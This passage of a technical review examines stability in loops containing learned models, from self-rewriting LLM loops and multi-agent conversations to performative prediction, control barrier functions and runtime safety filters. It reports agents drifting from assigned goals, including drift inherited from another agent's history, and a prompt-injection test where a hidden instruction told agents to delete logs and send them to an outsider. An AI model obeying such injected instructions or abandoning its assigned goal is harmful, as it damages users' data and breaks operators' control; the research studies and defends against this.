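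Researchers who study loops that contain a learned model ask whether the whole loop is stable, not just the model. In the simplest loop, the model's output becomes its next input. In a slower loop, the model's predictions change what people do, and developers retrain the model on the resulting data.

### Rewriting one sentence fifty times

Tacheny writes the simple loop as a[t+1] = F(a[t]), where a[t] is a text and F puts it into a fixed prompt and runs the model. The trajectory is the sequence of embeddings of these texts. A cluster is a stretch of the trajectory in which each embedding is similar enough to the one before and all lie within a set radius of their average, which Tacheny calls the attractor. One or two exceptions in a row don't end a cluster.

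A loop then belongs to one of three regimes:

- **Contractive:** from some step onwards, the trajectory stays in a single cluster.
- **Oscillatory:** the trajectory keeps moving between a finite set of clusters.
- **Exploratory:** the trajectory never settles.

Tacheny ran two loops of 50 steps each on deepseek-r1:8b, a small open model, at a temperature of 0.8, which adds some randomness to its choice of words. Both loops started from the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations". Tacheny prompted the model in one loop to make the sentence slightly more fluent while preserving its meaning exactly, and in the other to summarise the text and then negate its main idea in an abstract way. The results cover one run of each loop. Similarity is on a scale where 1 means the same meaning.

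| | Rewriting | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the previous text | 0.82 to 0.95 | Mostly 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Similarity to the starting sentence | Settles near 0.75 | Mostly below 0.2 |
| Clusters | One to five, depending on the radius | None |
| Regime | Contractive | Exploratory |

Since the model was the same both times, Tacheny concludes that the prompt determines the regime. The difference is large enough to make this plausible for these two prompts, but an experiment with one model can't show how much the model matters.

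The contractive result is also less clear-cut than its label suggests. With the largest radius, a single cluster covers the whole run, while the smallest radius gives five. Tacheny describes the clusters as steadily tightening at every radius, but at the smallest radius the last two were looser than the first three. The wording also kept changing throughout the run, and some of the meaning changed with it. Every step was small, but by step 50 the sentence was about connections across "cultures and time zones" instead of cultures and generations.

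Tacheny acknowledges that fifty steps can't establish what happens in the long run, that there is no proof that the black box F brings texts closer together, and that the distances depend on the embedding model.

### Paraphrases that alternate

Tacheny defined the oscillatory regime but never observed it. The cluster method would probably have missed the simplest case, a loop that alternates between two texts, because it compares each text with the one just before. If the two texts have a similarity of 0.3, every step falls below the required 0.8, so the method finds no clusters and the loop looks exploratory. If the two texts are close in meaning, the method finds one cluster and the loop looks contractive.

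Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, compared each paraphrase with the one from two rounds earlier and found two-round cycles in all eight models they tested. In one example, GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases described the filibuster as a "safeguard" in round 7, a "protection" in round 8 and a "safeguard" again in round 9. The researchers measured the distance between two texts as the share of characters that must change to turn one into the other. On a scale where 1 means that every text is identical to the one two rounds before, Llama 3 70B scored 0.60 and Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.86 on English sentences.

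The cycles persisted when the researchers switched between four prompts at random, and when they switched between four models. They think the cycles arise because the original text is a good paraphrase of its paraphrase, so a model can easily return to it. Translating a text back and forth produced the same pattern.

These results don't necessarily contradict Tacheny's. Wang and colleagues kept the most probable of ten candidates in each round, which favours repetition. They also measured changes in wording, while Tacheny measured changes in meaning. A loop that alternates between "safeguard" and "protection" would count as cycling by Wang and colleagues' measure but as settled by Tacheny's.

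### Models in conversation

Two models that talk to each other also form a loop. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. Debates between copies of the same model began in a common region of the embedding space, whichever model it was, and then moved towards a region typical of that model. Selected runs with three different random seeds ended in comparable regions, and the pattern was the same when both copies had a neutral role instead of opposing ones.

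Ko and Geiping also report a separation score, but it is weak evidence and less convincing than the repeated runs. The score divides the average squared distance between two models' endpoints by the spread of one model's own endpoints, and they interpret values above 1 as separation. If two models both end at −1 in half of their debates and at 1 in the other half, they have the same distribution of endpoints. Yet their score is 2, because the average squared distance between them is 2 and the spread is 1. Four of the eight reported scores are below 2.

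When different models debated, each moved towards its partner's usual region, but by different amounts. Claude Haiku shifted its partners strongly, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily shifted. The prompt may determine whether a loop settles, but where it settles depends partly on the models in it, which testing each model separately wouldn't show.

Conversations between language models can settle into a pattern nobody intended. Ko and Geiping recount Anthropic's 2025 finding that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols with hardly any words. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments in which Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite all reached the last phases of this progression before the dialogue was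 half over and never left them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also assigned the phases, so the labels depend partly on one of the models under test. Such a conversation would count as contractive, though it is useless for almost any task.

### Drift in longer tasks

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found that a model's drift from its instructions levels off during a conversation, although many developers worry that it keeps growing. At every turn they measured the KL divergence D between the model under test and a reference model, GPT-4.1, that also received the original goal. Because D measures distance from a reference, it can reveal slow drift that the step-to-step divergence in AI dynamics stability would miss.

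They describe the process with a bound that, without any corrections, has the form

|D[t] − D\*| ≤ λᵗ|D[0] − D\*| + ε/(1 − λ),

where D\* is the level at which drift settles, λ is between 0 and 1, and ε is the largest random disturbance at any turn. This has the same shape as the bound in input-to-state stability. Reminding the model of its goal lowered the level. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimate of D\* fell from 20.4 to 17.6.

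The conversations lasted only about ten turns, too short to rule out slow growth. Dongre and colleagues infer a restoring force from D's tendency to rise less, or fall, when it is already high. But a random walk, which has no restoring force, will usually show the same tendency in a single run this short. The effect of the reminders is better evidence because the researchers introduced them themselves, although drift sometimes resumed afterwards.

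Results for agents on longer tasks are more mixed. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) followed agents over more than 100,000 tokens. All of them tended to drift more from their assigned goal when they had to adapt over a long period under pressure towards a different goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested newer agents in a simulated stock-trading job where the goal was to maximise profit, and found that they resisted such pressure better. But when these agents started with the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued the drift.

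The two cases had the same model weights and assigned goal, and differed only in their starting state. The loop therefore behaves a little like the two-unit network in an earlier section, which returned to zero from nearby states but stayed at (1, 1) if it started there. Tests that always begin with a clean transcript would miss the second behaviour.

Whether a disturbance lasts also depends on how much of the transcript the loop keeps. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, ran 30-step loops, mostly on GPT-4o-mini. When the loop kept only the latest 12,000 characters, most disturbances had no lasting effect, because they dropped out of the text the model could read. When it kept everything, large disturbances usually had a lasting effect. A developer can therefore make a loop more or less stable by changing how much of the transcript it keeps, without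 changing the model. But keeping less of the transcript also removes useful instructions. Repeating the goal at intervals, as Dongre and colleagues did, is one way to keep the task in the text while disturbances drop out.

Kaplanski also found that two undisturbed runs from the same prompt ended in different clusters about 35% of the time. A researcher who compares one disturbed run with one undisturbed run can easily mistake this random variation for an effect of the disturbance. The variation is also a reason not to rely much on experiments that run each prompt only once, as Tacheny's do.

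### A long-run equilibrium for almost every language model

*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) studies a language model that keeps adding tokens to its own text and drops the oldest token when its context window is full. The state of this loop is the text in the window. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one, so the loop is a Markov chain. The paper proves that if every token always has some chance of coming next, the loop has exactly one long-run distribution over texts and approaches it from any prompt.

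The theorem guarantees that the loop converges to this equilibrium distribution, but it applies to a model with random weights as well as a good one, so a developer can't use it to tell them apart. It also guarantees that the prompt, including any safety instructions in it, eventually stops affecting the loop's output. The theorem's assumption fails for the many systems that exclude unlikely tokens when they generate text.

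Convergence can also be too slow to matter. Zekri and colleagues trained a toy model with two tokens and a context of three. It reached its long-run distribution in about 300 steps at a temperature of 1, but hadn't reached it after a million steps at 0.2. For GPT-3, the number of possible full contexts has more than 9,600 digits, and their formula guarantees nothing useful until the model has written at least as many tokens as there are contexts. Actual convergence may be much faster, but the formula doesn't show whether it is. The experiments of 2025 and 2026 are more informative for developers because they measure what loops do over tens of steps or over one long task.

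### Predictions that change their own data

Suppose a company uses a model to forecast how many days a job will take, and its staff partly fill whatever time they are given. A job takes 1 day plus e times the forecast, where e measures how strongly people respond. Every month, the company retrains the model on the latest jobs. If θ is the forecast, the next one is

θ[t+1] = 1 + eθ[t].

With e = 0.5 and a first forecast of 0, the forecasts go 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and approach 2. The loop settles there because a forecast of 2 days makes jobs take 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 days, so retraining doesn't change the forecast. With e = 1.2, the forecasts go 0, 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and grow without limit. The model fits its latest data perfectly each month, but the next jobs take longer than it forecast, and the gap grows every month.

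The formula comes from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. Write D(θ) for the distribution of the data that appear when the model with parameters θ is in use, and ℓ for the model's error. A model is performatively stable if

θ\* = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ\*).

In words, no other model would do better on the data that this model causes. Retraining would simply return the same model.

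Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

e < γ/β.

Here e limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the parameters. γ is a minimum for how sharply the error curves upwards around its lowest point, and β is a maximum for how fast the error's slope changes with the parameters or the data. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most eβ/γ. For the squared error in the job example, γ and β are equal, so the condition eβ/γ < 1 becomes e < 1.

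The term "performative stability" can mislead a control engineer, because it describes what control theory calls an equilibrium. With e = 1.2, the value θ = −5 is performatively stable, since 1 + 1.2 × (−5) = −5. A negative duration is impossible, but the arithmetic is the same for quantities that can be negative. If the company starts at −4.9, the distance from −5 grows from 0.1 to 0.12 and then 0.144, so the equilibrium is unstable in Lyapunov's sense.

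Some loops have no stable point. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever an app puts the chance of a jam at 50% or more, and otherwise crowd onto it. If the app predicts a jam, the road stays clear. After retraining on that result, the app predicts a clear road, and the road jams. The next retraining makes it predict a jam again, so the forecasts alternate forever.

Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining on earlier datasets as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest alone. Suppose people react against an estimate, so that e = −1.2. With only the latest data, the estimates go 0, 1, −0.2, 1.24, −0.49 and swing more and more widely. With equal weight on the last two datasets, they go 0, 1, 0.4, 0.16, 0.66, 0.51 and settle near 0.45. The same averaging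 doesn't stabilize the loop with e = 1.2, because those forecasts all move in one direction and there is no swing to damp.

For ordinary retraining, the 2026 survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* still lists the same requirements on the error function and the data, and there is no guarantee if any of them fails. Deep networks usually fail the requirement on γ, because their error doesn't curve upwards everywhere as the weights change. The survey also notes that developers stop retraining when the updates become small. If e is close to 1, they may stop too early. With e = 0.99, an update of 0.01 days still leaves the forecast about a day short of where it will settle.

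### Why a stable point need not be the best one

Retraining fits the model to the latest data and does not account for the possibility that a different model would have produced data that are easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, and their example also applies to loans.

Suppose a bank's applicants fall into two groups of equal size, one high-risk and one low-risk. If the bank forecast a 50% chance of default for everyone, 70% of the high-risk group and 30% of the low-risk group would default. A higher forecast leads to a higher interest rate, which causes more defaults. The high-risk group's default rate rises by 2 percentage points for every 10 points its forecast is above 50%, and the low-risk group's falls by 2 points for every 10 points its forecast is below 50%.

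The stable forecast for the high-risk group is 75%. It leads to a default rate of 75%, so it is exactly right, and the average squared error is 0.1875. A forecast of about 83% is too high, since only about 77% of the group then default, but its error is lower, at 0.183, because the outcomes are more predictable. Perdomo and colleagues call this second model performatively optimal. They also prove that, for suitable error functions, stable and optimal models are close together when predictions only weakly affect the data.

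"Optimal" here refers only to prediction error. Both models cause more defaults in the high-risk group than a flat forecast of 50% would. A bank that wanted fewer defaults would have to include defaults in the objective it minimises.

### Where the system ends

Ullrich and colleagues classify transformers as non-stationary, so in their scheme developers test them for robustness and sensitivity but not for stability. Yet the loops above can settle, drift or run away even if they contain a transformer, so the classification depends on whether one counts the model or the whole loop as the system.

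| System under assessment | What carries over to the next step | Class |
|---|---|---|
| A transformer called once | Nothing | Non-stationary |
| A transformer that reads its own earlier output | The text so far | Dynamic |
| An agent that reads its own notes | The notes | Dynamic |
| A model that keeps retraining on data it has influenced | The weights and the data | Dynamic |

The same text generation can be described with or without memory. A transformer can reread the whole text for each new token, which requires no memory. To save time, most servers instead store intermediate results for the earlier tokens and process only the newest one. The stored results then act as a memory h that each input updates, as in the definition of a dynamic system. The output is the same apart from rounding. This may explain why Ullrich and colleagues have examples among both dynamic and non-dynamic systems.

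The distinction can also apply inside the model. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) treats the repeated layers of a looped model as a dynamical system, in which a stable fixed point marks the end of the reasoning. One could analyse the equilibria of the model's internal state with Lyapunov's definition. But this state lasts only for one use of the model, so it doesn't count in data control, and neither does recall in a Hopfield network.

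There are good reasons to classify a transformer as memoryless. Control engineers also have to choose where to draw a system's boundary. They can call u = −2x a memoryless controller and say that the loop around it is unstable, because these statements are about two different systems. The classification is also useful to a supplier who sells one transformer to a clinic and a car maker without knowing what either will build around it. The supplier can tell both customers that the model has no hidden history, so anyone can test it on any input in any order.

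A transformer-based agent is much easier to test than a recurrent network because its state is text. A tester can write any history into the prompt and observe the next step. The experiments on inherited goal drift used this method, with one agent receiving another agent's past. With a recurrent network, a tester would first have to find inputs that lead to the hidden state of interest, or gain access to the network's internals. An engineer who examines an agent's particular design, as data control requires, will find the notes and class the agent as dynamic.

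The defence holds as long as nobody applies the model's class to the product built from it. Someone can know how a transformer responds to every single input without knowing what happens when its outputs are fed back as inputs. Similarly, testing u = −2x alone would reveal no fault. The class should therefore be assigned to the system people will use, and the safety documents should state that system's boundary.

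The clinic's message sorter is non-stationary as long as it handles each message separately, and the clinic can test messages one at a time. If the clinic later lets the sorter keep notes on patients, its weights stay the same but its class changes. A wrong note from Monday could make it mark the same patient's messages as routine all week, so the clinic would have to test sequences of messages and check whether the sorter recovers.

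## Where the definitions disagree, and whether a stable system is a safe one

Whether the clinic's sorter recovers from a wrong note depends on its memory, but some definitions of stability leave memory out. A much simpler system is enough to show how far the definitions disagree.

Suppose a car predicts how fast a pedestrian will move towards the road. Ten times a second it measures the pedestrian's speed in that direction, x, and updates a memory h:

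h[t+1] = a·h[t] + (1 − a)·x[t].

The number a sets how much of the old estimate, h, the predictor keeps at each step. The predictor outputs a normal distribution centred on h, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres per second. When a is 0.9 and a person who was standing still suddenly walks towards the road at 1.5 metres per second, h rises from 0 to 0.15, 0.285 and 0.407 over the next three steps, and approaches 1.5.

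### One predictor under four definitions

The predictor passes the classical test. While the pedestrian's speed is constant, the equilibrium is h = x, and the distance between h and x shrinks by 10% at every step. If the speed keeps changing, there is no equilibrium, but two copies of the predictor that receive the same measurements still converge to each other at the same rate.

The predictor is also AI dynamics stable after the sudden move, because the KL divergence between its successive outputs is 0.045, then 0.036, then 0.030, and keeps falling. If the pedestrian sped up gradually instead, the divergence would rise, and the same predictor would fail this definition unless the developer exempted every step.

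Perturbation stability depends on how much change in the output the test allows. If one measurement is 0.2 metres per second too high, the next prediction is 0.02 too high. The predictor fails a test that requires the output to stay exactly the same, but passes one that allows a change of 0.05. ISO would call the second a test of sensitivity. If a badly calibrated camera always reads 0.2 too high, the prediction will eventually be 0.2 too high as well, which a test that alters single measurements wouldn't reveal.

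Shift stability depends on how people behave in other towns, which nobody can find out by examining the predictor. The developers might have chosen a = 0.9 in a town where people who approach the kerb usually keep walking. In a town where most people stop at the kerb, people with the same measurements behave differently.

By contrast, the frozen sepsis model from the study by Subbaswamy and colleagues turns one patient's record into a risk estimate and stores nothing. AI dynamics stability doesn't apply to it. It passes the classical test only trivially, as a model with random weights would, so the table lists this result as no verdict. The table also includes a slower version of the pedestrian predictor, with a = 0.99.

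| Definition | Predictor, a = 0.9 | Predictor, a = 0.99 | Frozen sepsis model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov stability | Stable | Stable | No verdict |
| AI dynamics stability after a sudden move | Stable | Stable | No verdict |
| Perturbation stability, one reading 0.2 m/s too high | Passes if the tolerance is at least 0.02 m/s | Passes if the tolerance is at least 0.002 m/s | Depends on which values the tester alters, and the tolerance |
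| Shift stability | Depends on how people walk elsewhere | Depends on how people walk elsewhere | Depends on how other hospitals order tests |

Algorithmic stability and performative stability would not help here, because they describe a training procedure and a retraining loop.

### Does the system need a memory?

Ullrich and colleagues reserve the word "stable" for systems with memory, while ISO applies it to any system. Much of this disagreement is about vocabulary, but a theorem by Miller and Hardt also makes the boundary less firm than it looks. If the gaps between a recurrent model's states shrink by a factor λ at every step, a model that reads only the latest k inputs can replace it. If the output is the state itself, the two differ by at most ε as long as

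k ≥ log[LB / ((1 − λ)ε)] / log(1/λ),

where B is the largest possible input and L limits how strongly one input can change the state.

For the pedestrian predictor, λ is 0.9 and L is 0.1. If nobody moves faster than 3 metres per second, the latest 55 measurements are enough to reproduce every prediction to within 0.01 metres per second. A developer could therefore build a version that receives the latest 55 measurements at once and stores nothing between predictions. Ullrich and colleagues would class this version as non-stationary and would not test it for stability, although it makes practically the same predictions as the original.

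No experiment can settle which use of the word is right, but engineers can find out how long an old input affects the output, which matters more for safety. For the predictor, they can work this out from the formula. For a trained network, they can try to prove that gaps shrink, or they can feed it the same recent inputs after different histories and compare the outputs. When the effect of old inputs never fades, as with an agent that keeps notes, no fixed window of recent inputs can replace the memory, so Ullrich and colleagues are right to want separate tests for it.

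### Close to what?

The definitions also disagree about what a stable system should stay close to. In Lyapunov stability it is a resting state, and in incremental stability it is a second copy of the system. AI dynamics stability compares each output distribution with the previous one, perturbation stability compares the output for an altered input with the output for the original input, and shift stability compares distributions in different places.

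None of these is the pedestrian's true speed. Suppose a programming error subtracts 0.1 at every step:

h[t+1] = 0.9h[t] + 0.1x[t] − 0.1.

The estimate now settles 1 metre per second too low, so the car treats someone walking at 1.5 metres per second as if they were moving at 0.5. But every verdict in the table stays the same, because the error moves the equilibrium without changing how the predictor reacts to anything.

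Small changes can add up when language models run in a loop, as they did in Tacheny's rewriting loop, so results from such loops suggest comparing each output with a fixed reference rather than with the previous output. For a pedestrian predictor, the best reference is probably what the pedestrian did next, which the car can measure a moment later.

Recordings of near misses could help settle the question. Engineers could calculate each of these distances for the seconds before an incident and check which gives the earliest warning with the fewest false alarms. The answer may depend on the hazard, because a tracker that loses someone behind a van has a different problem from one that has been moved to another town.

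### A proof, a test or a monitor?

One line of algebra proves that the pedestrian predictor is stable for all later time. Researchers have proved the same kind of stability for neural controllers of machines with up to ten state variables, but their proofs assume that perception errors stay within a limit, and nobody can derive that limit for an unfamiliar street.

Testing a network requires no equations, but ISO acknowledges that passing a test guarantees nothing. Test results also go out of date, so ISO recommends checking a network again after moving it to hardware that calculates with different precision. If a network keeps learning in use, ISO requires tests on both the new data and the old.

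A monitor observes the conditions the car is actually in, but it detects errors late. If the car predicts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds, the monitor can't detect that the prediction was wrong until those two seconds have passed.

Proofs and tests can also give different results for the same system. Miller and Hardt found that recurrent networks whose weights violate their stability condition often behave stably on realistic data. Requiring a proof would exclude these networks, while accepting tests would admit them, but only for data like the test data.

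Proofs would be the best evidence for most machines if there were a reliable upper limit on perception errors in new places and weather. Without one, a proof about the control loop still depends on tests of the perception system and a monitor that checks whether conditions have changed.

### A stable predictor can be too slow

None of this shows that a stable system is safe. The predictor takes 22 steps, or 2.2 seconds, to register 90% of a sudden move when a = 0.9, and 230 steps, or 23 seconds, when a = 0.99.

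The slower predictor looks better in stability tests. Its first step after the sudden move is a tenth as long, so the KL divergence is a hundredth as large. It also meets a stricter tolerance for faulty readings. A developer might have good reason to choose it, because if measurement errors are random and independent, a = 0.99 reduces the typical error in the estimate to 7% of that in a single reading, compared with 23% for a = 0.9.

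Suppose the car brakes when h exceeds 0.5 metres per second. The faster predictor triggers the brakes after 4 steps and the slower one after 41. At 10 metres per second, the car travels 4 metres before braking with the faster predictor and 41 metres with the slower one. After 41 steps, the pedestrian has walked about 6 metres, far enough to be in front of the car.

If a is 1, the predictor ignores every measurement, so the car would never brake for anyone who had been standing still. The predictor is still Lyapunov stable and AI dynamics stable, and 1 is the only value of a that passes the strict version of the perturbation test.

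Control engineers know this and normally specify a response time as well as stability. But a safety document for a learned system that reported only stability would omit the response time, which determines whether the car stops soon enough.

### Going over a limit on the way to rest

A stable system can also cause harm while it is settling. Suppose x₁ is a car's distance from the centre of its lane in centimetres, and x₂ is a steering error in degrees:

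x₁[t+1] = 0.9x₁[t] + 5x₂[t]
x₂[t+1] = 0.9x₂[t]

In matrix form, the rows are (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.9). By the standard matrix test, this system is asymptotically stable, so every trajectory converges to zero. If the car starts at (0, 1), in the middle of the lane with a steering error of 1 degree, it is 5t × 0.9ᵗ⁻¹ centimetres from the centre after t steps. The distance is 5, 9 and 12.15 centimetres after the first three steps, peaks near 19.4 at steps 9 and 10, and doesn't fall below 1 again until step 55. If the car must stay within 15 centimetres of the centre, it breaks the limit at step 5.

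Lyapunov's definition allows for this. It requires only that, for a limit of 15, there is some starting distance δ small enough to keep the system within that limit. Here, a car that starts in the centre of the lane stays within the limit if the steering error is at most about 0.77 degrees. A stability proof can support a safety claim only if it gives this number, rather than just showing that one exists.

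A stable system can move very far from zero before it settles. *Peak Effects in Stable Linear Difference Equations* (Polyak, Shcherbakov and Smirnov, 2018) gives an example in which each new value depends on the previous seven, and solutions fade roughly like (6/7)ᵗ in the long run. Starting from six zeros followed by a one, the values climb to about 20,400 before they return to zero. Starting from alternating ones and minus ones, the peak is about 778,000. But starting from seven ones, the values never exceed 1, so an engineer who tried only that start would see no problem.

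Constant small disturbances can be just as serious. In the same example, noise of size ε can push the value up by almost 823,543ε. The response is bounded, as input-to-state stability requires, but the bound is too large to be useful. Polyak and colleagues point out that in nonlinear machines, a large excursion can also carry the state out of the region where the linear approximation holds, so the stability proof no longer applies.

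### Keeping the state inside a safe set

A more direct approach is to define which states are harmful and prove that the system never enters them. A set of states is invariant if every trajectory that starts inside it stays inside. In the lane example, the largest invariant set within the 15-centimetre limit includes (0, 0.7) but not (0, 1), so this method identifies (0, 1) as a dangerous start.

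Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, connect the difference to computer science's distinction between safety, which means that bad things never happen, and liveness, which means that good things eventually do. Asymptotic stability is a kind of liveness, because the state eventually reaches its equilibrium. Invariance is a kind of safety. They argue that control theorists have given liveness much more attention than safety.

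The basic theorem dates from the 1940s. Let B(x) be a function that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. Nagumo proved that, for smooth systems and a smooth boundary, the set is invariant exactly when B never decreases at the boundary. A control barrier function extends this condition to the interior. At every state there must be some command for which

dB/dt ≥ −α(B),

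where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The margin may shrink, but more and more slowly as it runs out.

Suppose a car approaches a person standing in the road and must stay at least 2 metres away. If the gap is g metres, let B = g − 2 and α(B) = B. B falls at the car's speed v, so the condition becomes v ≤ g − 2. The car may drive at up to 10 metres per second when the gap is 12 metres, and up to 3 metres per second when it is 5 metres.

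A safety filter is a program that checks each command against such a condition before the machine carries it out. If a planner proposes 8 metres per second at a gap of 5 metres, the filter reduces the command to 3, the closest value that meets the condition. It works with any planner, including a neural network that nobody understands. (A real car can't change its speed instantly, so its filter also has to take account of its braking distance.)

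Lyapunov's condition would be too strict here. The margin could never shrink, so the car could not approach the person at all, even from 100 metres away. Ames and colleagues criticise earlier methods for this reason. Their own condition is no stricter than necessary. They show that if the safe set is bounded and has a smooth boundary, and some controller can keep the system inside it, then B meets the condition there.

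If the person steps forward and the gap drops to 1 metre, B is −1 and the condition becomes v ≤ −1, so the car has to back away. Ames and colleagues prove that such controllers make the safe set itself asymptotically stable, which is a more useful form of stability. In the other direction, *Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions* (2020) proves that every system that remains safe under small disturbances has a barrier function that is also a Lyapunov function for a set. *Smooth Converse Lyapunov-Barrier Theorems for Asymptotic Stability with Safety Constraints* (2020) covers systems that must both avoid harm and reach a goal, but its theorems don't show how to construct the functions.

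### Filters that rely on learned representations

The car's filter needs the gap as an input, but many robots have only camera images, and for some kinds of harm nobody can write down B. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a robot arm that has to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. Without a filter, the arm always spilled the sweets.

Researchers handle such tasks with a world model, a network that compresses each observation into a list of numbers, called a latent, and predicts how the latent will change. They then train a barrier or a similar safety score on the latents. The filter in the sweets experiment can score thousands of possible actions directly in 10 milliseconds. Running the world model for each action was too slow and used too much memory, even for 50 actions.

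The latent state may not contain the information needed for safety. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes an experiment in which a robot had to lift a pan before it overheated. A filter trained on ordinary camera images failed to prevent burns in 17 of 20 trials. With a filter whose training also included infrared images, the robot lifted the pan every time.

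*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) explains why a better filter can't always solve this. If a safe state and a dangerous one produce the same latent, any filter that uses only the latent must allow an action in both states or block it in both. So a proof that the latent stays in a safe set doesn't necessarily show that the robot stays safe.

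Mootz and colleagues group similar latents and actions into cells to measure how many safe actions a filter must refuse. Suppose a cell contains 98 recorded actions that turned out safe and 2 that led to failure. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all 100 to avoid the failures. The overlap is the share of all safe actions that lie in such mixed cells. They prove that this kind of filter must refuse at least that share to accept none of the recorded failures. In a navigation task, they compared three ways to use safety labels. A separate encoder trained only on those labels had the lowest overlap. Its filter also refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals.

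The filters in that comparison all have the same statistical guarantee. Mootz and colleagues set the threshold using hazardous actions held out from training. With 19 or more of these, they can limit the chance of accepting a new hazardous action to 5%. This limit applies to a single action, not a whole journey. If a planner proposes 20 hazardous actions and the filter's errors are independent, the chance of accepting at least one could be 64%.

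The guarantee also assumes that hazards in use come from the same distribution as those used to set the threshold. This assumption may fail when a robot moves to a different building. So a system with a safety filter still needs predictions that hold across environments, even though the filter was designed for a different problem.

### Filters for language-model agents

Most guardrails for language models block a dangerous output and stop there. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, point out that doing nothing can also be dangerous, as when a model refuses to steer a car that is heading for an obstacle. Their guardrail has to choose a safe alternative. It estimates

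V(z) = max over policies of [min over t ≥ 0 of the margin to failure at time t],

where z is the agent's representation of its situation. V is the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it does its best to avoid failure. The safe set consists of the situations where V is at least zero.

Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model as a guardrail that estimates V and chooses recovery actions. In a driving simulation with text descriptions, it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, prompted to do the same job, failed in 59.4%. A guardrail with access to the simulator's true state failed in 13.2%, so much of the trained guardrail's failure rate may come from the difficulty of the task. In a shopping task with eight starting carts, the trained guardrail kept the total under budget seven times, the same as GPT-4o without special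 training.

The results are encouraging, but V is a learned estimate and nobody has proved that the safe set is correct. The guardrail also overestimated its ability to recover, and identified only 56% of the actions after which its recovery policy failed. Training the guardrail requires a simulator that reliably shows which outcomes are harmful, and many tasks don't have one.

Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, obtain a guarantee by simplifying the problem. They consider agents that call software tools, where some calls, such as deleting a file, can't be undone. Engineers describe the situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write and whether someone has confirmed the change. Logs from ordinary use show how each call changes these facts. The filter then calculates

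V_k(s) = max over permitted calls and plausible probabilities q of Σ q(s′)V_{k−1}(s′),

where V_k(s) is a limit on the probability of harm within k more calls from situation s. The plausible probabilities are those the logs don't rule out. Because the calculation assumes the worst permitted call at every step, the result covers any language model behind the filter. An operator can replace the model without repeating the analysis.

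In a small test where the true probabilities were known, the filter certified a risk of at most 7.2%, and the true worst case was 0.9%. Baheri and Wei then tested seven controllers, six of them based on open language models, on a file-system task. Some episodes included a hidden instruction to delete logs and send them to an outsider. Without the filter, some controllers caused no harm, while the worst caused harm in 84.7% of episodes. With the filter, none of the 1,050 episodes had a harmful outcome.

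For the largest language model, the attack worked in 31 of 39 episodes without the filter. The filter blocked all 39 deletions, and the model completed its task as often as before. A smaller model's success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7%, because a blocked call made it go back and get the confirmation it had skipped.

The guarantee assumes that the current facts on the engineers' list and the chosen call determine the probabilities of what happens next, whatever happened earlier. If earlier history can change those probabilities by a total of η, the limit on risk rises by up to Tη/2 for a task of T calls. For ten calls, an η of 0.02 could add 10 percentage points. Baheri and Wei can test this assumption with logs, but they note that such tests can never prove it. The engineers also have to list every possible result of each call.

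Their method assumes that stopping and handing control to a person is always safe. This is reasonable for file deletion but not for a moving car, so Pandya and colleagues train a recovery policy. ISO also accepts that a system can be robust by detecting unusual conditions and handing control to an operator, if the detection works.

Researchers have also applied barriers to the text itself. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, combine a barrier with a Lyapunov function so that a toxicity score stays a set distance below its limit. An ordinary barrier would let the score come arbitrarily close. If B is the distance to the limit and m the required margin, one of their functions is

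V = log[B / (B − m)],

which grows without bound as B approaches m. The proof covers an idealised transformer that changes continuously, with an unrestricted correction to its first token. Singh and colleagues state that it makes no claim about deployed language models. A low toxicity score is also a narrow idea of safety, since a politely worded message can still recommend a fatal dose.

### What stability still contributes

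Systems with safety filters still need stability, because it limits how long a disturbance matters. If one measurement is 3 metres per second too high, the predictor with a = 0.9 is 0.3 too high at the next step, and its error falls below 0.01 within 3.4 seconds. The warehouse robot that adds up its movements lacks this property, so a single bad estimate affects its position for the rest of the day.

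Stability also makes testing more manageable. By Miller and Hardt's formula, a tester needs only the latest 5.5 seconds of measurements to know the prediction to within 0.01 metres per second. There are still far too many possible sequences to try them all, but an hour of recorded traffic contains about 650 separate stretches of this length. After an accident, an investigator can reproduce the prediction to the same accuracy from a 5.5-second recording. With a = 0.99, the recording would have to cover almost a minute.

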